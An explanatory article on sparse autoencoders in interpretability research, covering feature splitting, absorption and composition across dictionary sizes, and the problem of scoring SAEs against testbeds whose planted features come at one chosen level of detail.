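# Feature splitting and the scoring of interpretability methods on testbeds with planted features

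## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and planted features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Ideally, each part corresponds to one feature that the model represents, such as whether the text is in Arabic script. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers cannot check directly whether an SAE has found them. They therefore also test SAEs on artificial data, which they generate from a list of features they wrote themselves. They must choose a level of detail for that list, and an SAE may describe the same data at a different level.

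### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, so we can talk about directions and angles between vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model whose activation vectors had 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer. Interpreting such a vector one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

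Work on SAEs starts instead from the linear representation hypothesis. On this view a feature is a property of the input, for example "mentions a dog", and the model stores each feature as a direction in the space. The activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. $c_i$ is zero for most features on most inputs.

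Researchers disagree about what the linear representation hypothesis claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), some researchers mean only that each feature has a one-dimensional direction. Others mean linearity in the mathematical sense, where two features together produce the sum of their vectors and doubling a feature's strength doubles the length of its vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) identifies a separate assumption, that the next layer can read out the features with a linear operation. The artificial data described below are linear in the mathematical sense by construction, whether or not language models' representations are.

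A space of *n* dimensions has room for at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied how small networks store more features than they have dimensions, for instance five features in two dimensions. They called this superposition. It works when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Because the features' directions can't all be at right angles, a reading of one feature can also pick up others, which is called interference.

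*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features are represented by directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength *t*, the inner products of the activation vector with the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the interference and leaves the correct strengths of *t*, 0 and 0. If all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can tell this input from one with no features, though such collisions are rare when features are sparse.

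Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, which weakens them as evidence for it. If two features at right angles each have their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features still do not overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that SAE-type methods can find interpretable features without superposition. Superposition is still the main reason for giving an SAE more entries than the vector has dimensions.

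### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE starts from a large collection of activation vectors and estimates both the directions and the strengths in their weighted sums. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of strengths give the same vector, so the problem is solvable only if we assume that most of the strengths are zero. Mathematicians knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning long before language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied the autoencoder version to language models at about the same time.

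The encoder takes an activation vector and produces a list of strengths $z$, one for each entry in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j w_j$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$, which is ReLU or a variant of it, sets most strengths to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, and a latent fires when its strength $z_j$ is above zero. The vector $w_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Many papers also call latents "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025)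 uses "feature" for something in the model and "latent" for something in the SAE. The distinction matters here because the question is how the two correspond.

Training adjusts the SAE to make a loss small. In the standard form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. The second is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which makes it costly to use many latents at once. Other designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest strengths on each input and needs no penalty, and McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly.

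Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average vector. They report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input. Neither these metrics nor the loss measures whether the SAE has found the model's features. Researchers hope that an SAE can reconstruct the activations well from few latents only if it finds the right directions.

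Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder to the stronger methods of classical dictionary learning, partly because it scales to very large data sets (they used 8 billion activation vectors). They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

### The user chooses the dictionary size

The user sets the number of latents, called the width or dictionary size, before training. Cunningham and colleagues set it to a multiple *R* of the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

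Public collections of SAEs offer the same choice. For selected layers of Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million latents, and with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. For a single layer of one model, a user can therefore download about a dozen different decompositions of what the layer represents.

In their survey, Shi and colleagues warn against treating these widths as counts of features. They cite an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. They also quote the team behind the first Gemma Scope collection, who caution that an SAE with 30 million latents would not establish that the model has 30 million features, since many latents probably overlap.

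Dictionary size affects what the latents represent as well as how many there are. In an example from *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a small dictionary may have a latent for punctuation in general, or for cars, while a large one has latents for commas, or for particular makes and models. Researchers call the replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones feature splitting.

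The granularity of features is their level of detail. For example, the same creature can be described as an "animal", a "dog" or a "poodle". Descriptions at any granularity can be true, but finer ones give more detail and require a longer list of features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. If they are only a description, there may be no single right granularity for an SAE to find.

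### Testbeds with planted features

Researchers can't directly measure which of two SAEs for the same layer has found more of a language model's true features, because those features are unknown. They rely instead on substitute measures, such as how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to distrust several of these. It compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, against 0.72. Because these scores barely differ between learned and nearly random directions, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

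A testbed supplies the missing answer key. In the usual kind, the builder starts from the linear representation hypothesis and makes it true by construction:

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i$$

The researcher first picks the directions $d_i$, which are the planted features, usually at random and more of them than there are dimensions. To make each artificial activation, a program samples which features are present and how strongly, then adds up their directions weighted by strength, sometimes with a constant offset. An SAE is trained only on the resulting vectors. The researcher then compares its decoder directions with the $d_i$, or compares when its latents fire with when the features were present. Bricken and colleagues describe toy models of this kind as crucial to their early progress, because they had found no satisfactory measure of success on the real model.

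Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with planted features. They planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 features present in a typical activation, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a planted feature as found if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction). In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the planted features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Without the list of planted features, researchers could not have detected these misses or the gap between the designs from the reconstruction figures.

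Some testbeds use a real network instead of generated vectors. A model trained on transcripts of chess games must represent the board position to predict legal moves, and the researcher knows that position. The researcher then scores an interpretability method against a list of board properties they thought worth testing. Shi and colleagues point out that such a list can include concepts the model barely represents and omit others it does represent.

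Testbeds of generated vectors also have limits. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest effort so far to standardise them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model, and that nobody knows how many features to plant or how much hierarchy to give them. They present their testbed as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE design that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real language model.

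### When the answer comes at another level of detail

In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, no planted feature was a broader or narrower version of another, so granularity was hardly an issue. Concepts in language do have broader and narrower versions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a golden retriever, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal, and they plant families of such features to make their data more realistic. The builder then has to decide which levels of each family go on the list.

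Suppose a builder plants a single feature, "dog", and an SAE returns three latents that fire on poodles, huskies and beagles. A strict scorer would call this a failure because no latent fires on all and only the dogs. A lenient scorer would reply that one of the three latents fires whenever a dog is present, so no information about dogs is lost. The reverse can also happen, with the breeds planted as features and a single latent for "dog" in the SAE. How to score the split depends largely on the data. If the generated vectors contain some real difference between poodles and huskies, the narrower latents describe that difference. If they don't, the SAE has divided one feature arbitrarily, and there seems to be little reason to give it full marks.

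The verdict matters in practice because researchers choose SAE designs partly by scores of this kind. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which became the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, lists measuring progress with new designs and selecting an SAE for a task among its uses. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the field advances when someone makes a small change to the design, the change scores best on the current measurements, and later work builds on it. For example, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team trained its SAEs with a loss that makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the input on its own. The team chose this loss because of earlier evidence that it reduces absorption, in which a broad latent does not activate on cases that a narrower latent captures instead.

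Researchers also use planted features to evaluate the other tests. Chanin checked whether several SAEBench measurements favour SAEs that match a planted list, and partly on that basis advised against using two of them. One of his reference points was an artificial SAE whose latents copy the planted features exactly, so its quality is perfect by definition. The advice may well be sound, since both measurements also got worse as SAEs trained for longer. But "quality" in this kind of check means agreement with the builder's list, including how finely the builder happened to divide the features.

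## How features change as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" when comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on a one-layer language model. As the dictionary grew, the number of latents for one kind of text increased. Later work distinguished two related changes, absorption and composition. All three can lower the SAE's loss, so training can produce them even if the language model uses the broader features.

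### The base64 latents

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64 strings, apparently on every token. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents together covered roughly the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

Two of the three latents were easy to explain, since one fired mostly on letters within base64 and the other mostly on digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to how the model's text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would have formed one token, so a single-digit token can't have another digit after it.

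The remaining latent had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. They decoded more examples and found that this latent's top examples contained text in ASCII, the standard code for English characters, while those of the other two latents did not. The larger dictionary had revealed a distinction in the model that nobody had been looking for.

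Bricken and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries using a measure they call masked cosine similarity. They computed the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on the tokens where the first latent fires, did the same for the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. They drew a link if this value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to read.

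The masking matters because a narrow latent is inactive on most of the broad latent's tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised split in which each narrow latent copies the broad latent's strength on its own share of the inputs and is inactive elsewhere. If a narrow latent has a share *s* of the broad latent's total squared strength, the ordinary cosine similarity between the two is √*s*. A narrow latent with a 1% share therefore scores only 0.1, but the similarity is 1 on the tokens where the narrow latent fires, because the two have identical strengths there.

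Latents could split or merge from one dictionary size to the next. As an example of splitting, the 512-latent SAE had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A larger dictionary had a version for machine learning text, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Because latents could also merge, a narrow latent could have more than one broad predecessor, so the links did not form a tree.

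### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting can remove a general category from the dictionary. When a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, each new latent is easy to interpret. However, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the language model may also use the fact that a token is a punctuation mark, which no latent now represents. That fact remains in the dictionary only as a component that the three decoder directions share.

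In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one latent that fires on female names and another for "Lily". The first may become a latent for "female names except Lily", while the "Lily" latent's decoder direction takes on the missing "female name" component. The reconstruction is as good as before. The exception is easy to overlook because researchers usually interpret a latent from examples on which it fires. They would see "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" and label it "female names".

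Feature composition merges independent features, such as "blue" and "square", into one latent for blue squares. Neither of these features implies the other, whereas a comma is always a punctuation mark.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that absorption is splitting with a leftover category. On this view, "female names except Lily" is one more narrow latent, for female names that have no latent of their own. If the dictionary grows until every name has its own latent, the broad one has no names left to cover and the split is complete. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term in *A is for Absorption*, also define absorption as a kind of splitting, but a problematic one, because the exceptions look arbitrary. They object less to a split with a clear rule. In one SAE they found separate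 latents for words starting with capital "L" and lowercase "l", and they note that either the pair or a single latent could be more useful, depending on the purpose.

Composition can look like splitting if the smaller dictionary is incomplete. If it has a latent for "blue" but none for shapes, then "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" look like three fragments of "blue". The second parent of "blue square" is visible only if the smaller dictionary also has a latent for "square". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found cases of this kind when they swapped latents between SAEs of different sizes. Some latents in the larger SAE closely resembled several latents in the smaller one. Others had no counterpart, so not everything new in a large dictionary comes from splitting.

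A common measure of composition also can't distinguish it from splitting. Bussmann and colleagues average each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any other latent, and *Tree SAE* (2026) adopts the same measure. Suppose that all the underlying directions are at right angles and equally strong. The latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" then have a cosine similarity of 1/2 because they share one of their two components. The latents for "comma" and "period" also have a similarity of 1/2 because they share the punctuation component. A high average therefore shows only that latents overlap.

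Some splits are plain improvements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions a latent that fires on "bank" in both financial and geographical contexts, then splits into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks. The original latent covered two concepts that share only a word, so the split loses no useful general category.

### What a combined latent saves

Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE can describe them with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two latents fire on every object. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one fires on every object. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, but the larger one halves L0, so any penalty on the number of active latents favours it. *Sparse autoencoders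 find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs do learn such combinations in a simple artificial setting inspired by an example of coloured shapes.

The standard loss penalises the sum of the strengths, so the reduction is somewhat smaller. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular unit vectors $b$ and $s$. Separate latents reconstruct $b+s$ with strengths of 1 each, a total of 2. A combined latent with the unit decoder direction $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$ needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but a combined latent still frees one of the *k* available latents to reconstruct something else.

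The same calculation works for splitting and absorption. In the table, each punctuation mark is the sum of a general direction and one of three specific directions. "Lily" is the sum of a "female name" direction and a direction of its own, while the other names have only the "female name" direction.

| Case | Latents if kept separate | Firing at once | Latents if combined | Firing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
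| Three colours and three shapes (composition) | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Comma, period and question mark (splitting) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "Lily" among female names (absorption) | 2 | 2 on "Lily", 1 on other names | 2 | 1 |

Only composition needs extra latents, and the number grows quickly. Three independent attributes with ten values each need 30 separate latents or 1,000 combined ones. In an SAE with limited width, most of those 1,000 latents are better used for other features, so composition should become more common as dictionaries grow. For punctuation, the combined dictionary is smaller as well as sparser. Width still matters because a narrow SAE may have only one latent for all punctuation, in which case it can't represent the differences between commas and periods, and this adds to its reconstruction error.

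*HiPACE* (2026) works out when a single broad latent is the better choice. In its model, *k* children of the same parent are present at once. With one latent per child, the penalty is *λk* and there is no reconstruction error. One latent for the parent incurs a penalty of only *λ* but leaves an error of *α*²*k*, where *α* is the size of the part of each child that the parent direction misses. The parent latent is therefore cheaper only if

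$$\alpha^2 k < \lambda (k-1)$$

This can't happen when *k* is 1. A punctuation mark is either a comma or a period, so if the SAE has latents available for both, the general latent always loses. (*HiPACE* calls the use of a single parent latent "parent absorption", which is close to the opposite of the usual meaning.)

Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for absorption. They take a parent direction $f_1$ and a child direction $f_2$ at right angles, where the child occurs only together with the parent, and describe a family of SAEs with a dial *δ* that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features are present, the child's latent fires with strength 1 and contributes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, while the parent's latent fires with strength 1 − *δ* and contributes the rest of $f_1$. The reconstruction is perfect at every setting. If both features are present with probability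 $p_{11}$, and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sum of strengths is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

More absorption always lowers the sparsity penalty. For example, if the parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares SAEs only within this one family, leaves out the offsets and lets decoder directions have any length, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs. The objection about length is minor. If all decoder directions must have length 1, the total strength when both features are present is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

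Dorrell answers more of the objection by deriving conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, assuming the standard loss and an ideal encoder. Under these conditions, if one latent fires only when another does, the two must have the same direction. A dictionary in which "dog" fires on all dogs and "labrador" on all labradors breaks this rule, even if the language model represents both features this way. Splitting and absorption both remove the violation by making the latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell also checked an SAE trained on OpenAI's GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Feature splitting is therefore poor evidence that a model has no general features, because the training objective would remove the general latent even if the model had the general feature.

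Experiments with planted features support this explanation. Chanin and colleagues planted four directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature (the child) occur only when another (the parent) did, still on 5% of inputs. The parent's latent no longer fired when the child was present, while the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. Only the co-occurrence pattern had changed, so it must have caused the failure.

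Absorption can also be partial, with the parent's latent firing weakly rather than not at all. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary slightly, this latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both features at full strength. It stopped firing when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent in 5% of cases, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both.

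Trained SAEs do not always match the theory's predictions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 planted features, some in parent-and-child pairs. Splitting appeared only in SAEs with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs. The merging that the theory predicts for such pairs never occurred, even when every feature belonged to a pair. But these SAEs recovered less than 4% of the planted features on average under every setting, so they were probably too far from any good solution to test the theory fairly.

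### "Lily" and the first-letter task

Bussmann and colleagues observed absorption in a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents and traced how latents changed from one size to the next. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fired on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent, or on "Sue", which another latent now fired on. This family of latents was hand-picked, so it illustrates absorption in a language model but doesn't show how common it is.

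To measure how common it is, researchers need a feature whose correct value they know for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which is easy to label and unambiguous. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a prompt that listed several words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation vector at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activations, and here it shows that the model represents the first letter. The researchers then checked whether the SAE had a latent that identified the same letter.

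No SAE matched the probes. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" and scored an F1 of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But this latent did not fire on "short", although the probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

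Chanin and colleagues checked that the model was using this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

Researchers measured splitting by counting how many latents it takes to recognise a letter. They trained a classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter "L", the second latent added about 0.08 because one latent covered capitals and the other lowercase. Each further latent added less than 0.01.

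To count absorption, they took the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the letter's latents, including those from a split, were silent. They estimated how much each remaining latent affected the model's answer. A token counted as absorbed if the most influential latent led the next by a clear margin and its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is then

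$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with this first letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, and splitting also became more frequent as L0 fell. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while those with a high L0 had the reverse problem. Bussmann and colleagues later used the same task to test SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents, they report an absorption rate of 0.49 and about three latents per letter.

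The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. The splitting measure counts how many latents in one dictionary represent a letter, but it doesn't show whether a smaller dictionary had a single latent for that letter. First letters are also unusual parent features, with thousands of words as children, so the rates may not carry over to concepts such as "punctuation".

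Work from 2026 has begun to address that last problem. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, using GPT-2 SAEs with 24,576 decoder directions. It counts full absorption when the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction, which replaces the step of switching latents off. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compares SAEs for a model that analyses medical images, with dictionaries at 8, 16 and 32 times a base size. The largest dictionary split features more and had many more latents that never fired, and the middle size gave the best balance.

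*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the newest public SAEs, from Gemma Scope 2, which have up to 262,000 latents and cover models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their makers trained them with the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, so they can't show how much an ordinary SAE of that width would absorb.

### Whether splitting ever stops

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a language model has an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE would return if its dictionary were unlimited. These features often come in tight groups with similar directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it returns broader latents that together represent roughly the same features. If this is right, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one.

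The conjecture would explain some odd latents in their small dictionaries, such as one that fired on every word beginning with the separate token "P". It was not obvious why the model would use capacity in this layer on such a latent, since simpler parts of the network could do the same job. Larger dictionaries instead had many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with different predictions about the next token.

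Combined latents continue to lower the loss even after every true feature has its own latent. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Dorrell argues that whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at that input could reconstruct it equally well with less total strength. With enough latents, one optimal solution therefore gives every input its own latent, except that inputs lying in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share one. Such a dictionary would be closer to a list of the training data than to a list of the model's features.

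A sparsity penalty can stop the process earlier. Dorrell shows that once the reconstruction error on every input is no larger than *λ*, adding a latent can't reduce the loss. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a plateau in an experiment where the number of meaningful features was limited. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks that depend on whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even. The SAEs ranged from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising across all the sizes tested.

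*Superposition as Lossy Compression* takes the plateau as a sign that the SAE has measured the network's own structure. Dorrell's result suggests caution, since the penalty can determine where the growth stops. The effect of sparsity also seems to depend on the setting, because sparser SAEs split more in the first-letter experiments. For a small network trained on three known tasks, a researcher can compare the plateau with the number of features the tasks require, but there is no such number for a language model.

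## Whether language models have one natural level of detail

Planting features at a single level of detail would be realistic if language models also had a single level. If a model's units are "comma" and "period", testbed builders should plant those features and score an SAE lower for returning "punctuation". Researchers disagree about what the units are, and some doubt that models have any.

### Two explanations of a split

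If the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues described above is correct, the finest splits are the true features. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose would then summarise many narrower features, such as "the" in topology.

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues the opposite. The model may have only a few simple features here, such as "the word is 'the'", "this is mathematical prose" and "the topic is topology", with directions close to right angles. The sparsity penalty then favors merging features that often occur together. A narrow SAE has room only for the most common combinations, such as "the" in mathematics, while a wider one can add "the" in topology. The latents become more specific as the dictionary grows, even though the model has no feature that specific.

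Till also expects these combinations to crowd out rare features. Suppose a model has two common features and a rare one, and the SAE has three latents. The SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use the three latents for "only the first common feature", "only the second" and "both", and ignore the rare feature.

A rough calculation shows when the second option has the lower loss. Let the features be perpendicular unit vectors, and assume that the SAE perfectly reconstructs whatever it has latents for. As with "blue" and "square", the combined latent lowers the total strength from 2 to about 1.41 whenever both common features are present. Ignoring the rare feature leaves an error of 1 where its latent would have cost only *λ*. The combination wins if

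$$0.59\,\lambda\,p_{\text{both}} > (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{rare}}$$

With *λ* = 0.1, the pair must occur about 15 times as often as the rare feature. Word and topic frequencies differ by far more than that, so the incentive is realistic.

Much of the evidence fits both hypotheses. Split latents have similar decoder directions, but that could be because the model stores related features close together or because the latents share a component. They also predict different next words, but a latent that merges "the" with "machine learning" would probably have the effects of both. The hypotheses differ over whether a narrow latent represents anything beyond the broader features it combines. If Till is right, the latent for "the" in topology is only the sum of a "the" feature and a topology feature.

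Till proposed penalising similar decoder directions during training. If the true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should barely worsen the reconstruction. A reader who tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents reported that a reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to 18. This quick first experiment suggests that a more perpendicular dictionary fits the activations almost as well, but it does not show that the model uses one.

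### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of true features more systematically. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller features). They tested completeness with their SAE stitching method, which moves latents from one SAE into another.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, the paper finds the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. It calls the latent novel if the cosine similarity is below 0.7. Otherwise it calls it a reconstruction latent, because the latent mostly reconstructs something the smaller SAE already covers.

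To check this division, they added latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE one at a time. Adding a latent should lower the reconstruction error if it carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and raise the error if it duplicates information already there, because the stitched SAE then adds the same component twice. Latents below the 0.7 threshold did tend to lower the error, and those above it to raise it.

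In this pair, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents were novel, and adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information altogether, rather than representing all the same information in less detail.

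The researchers couldn't simply add reconstruction latents, so they swapped them. They linked latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps almost always lowered L0, because the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents. The researchers could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest.

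Some of these groups contained the latents described in the previous section that have several parents. Till's account predicts such latents, but their existence doesn't show that every split is a combination.

The threshold is only a rule of thumb. A latent that combines three perpendicular, equally strong features has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. Adding such a latent should raise the error, so latents of this kind probably don't account for most of the 657. Leask and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.4 worked better for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, which makes counts of novel latents hard to compare between models.

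### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance.

Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The latent for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with "R".

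The researchers then measured how informative these parts were. They had GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's parts, along with descriptions of five latents, and asked which latent matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so a single part such as "sports" would often be enough to identify the rugby latent.

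The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary therefore often consist partly of latents from a smaller one, which is strong evidence that the larger dictionary's latents are not atomic.

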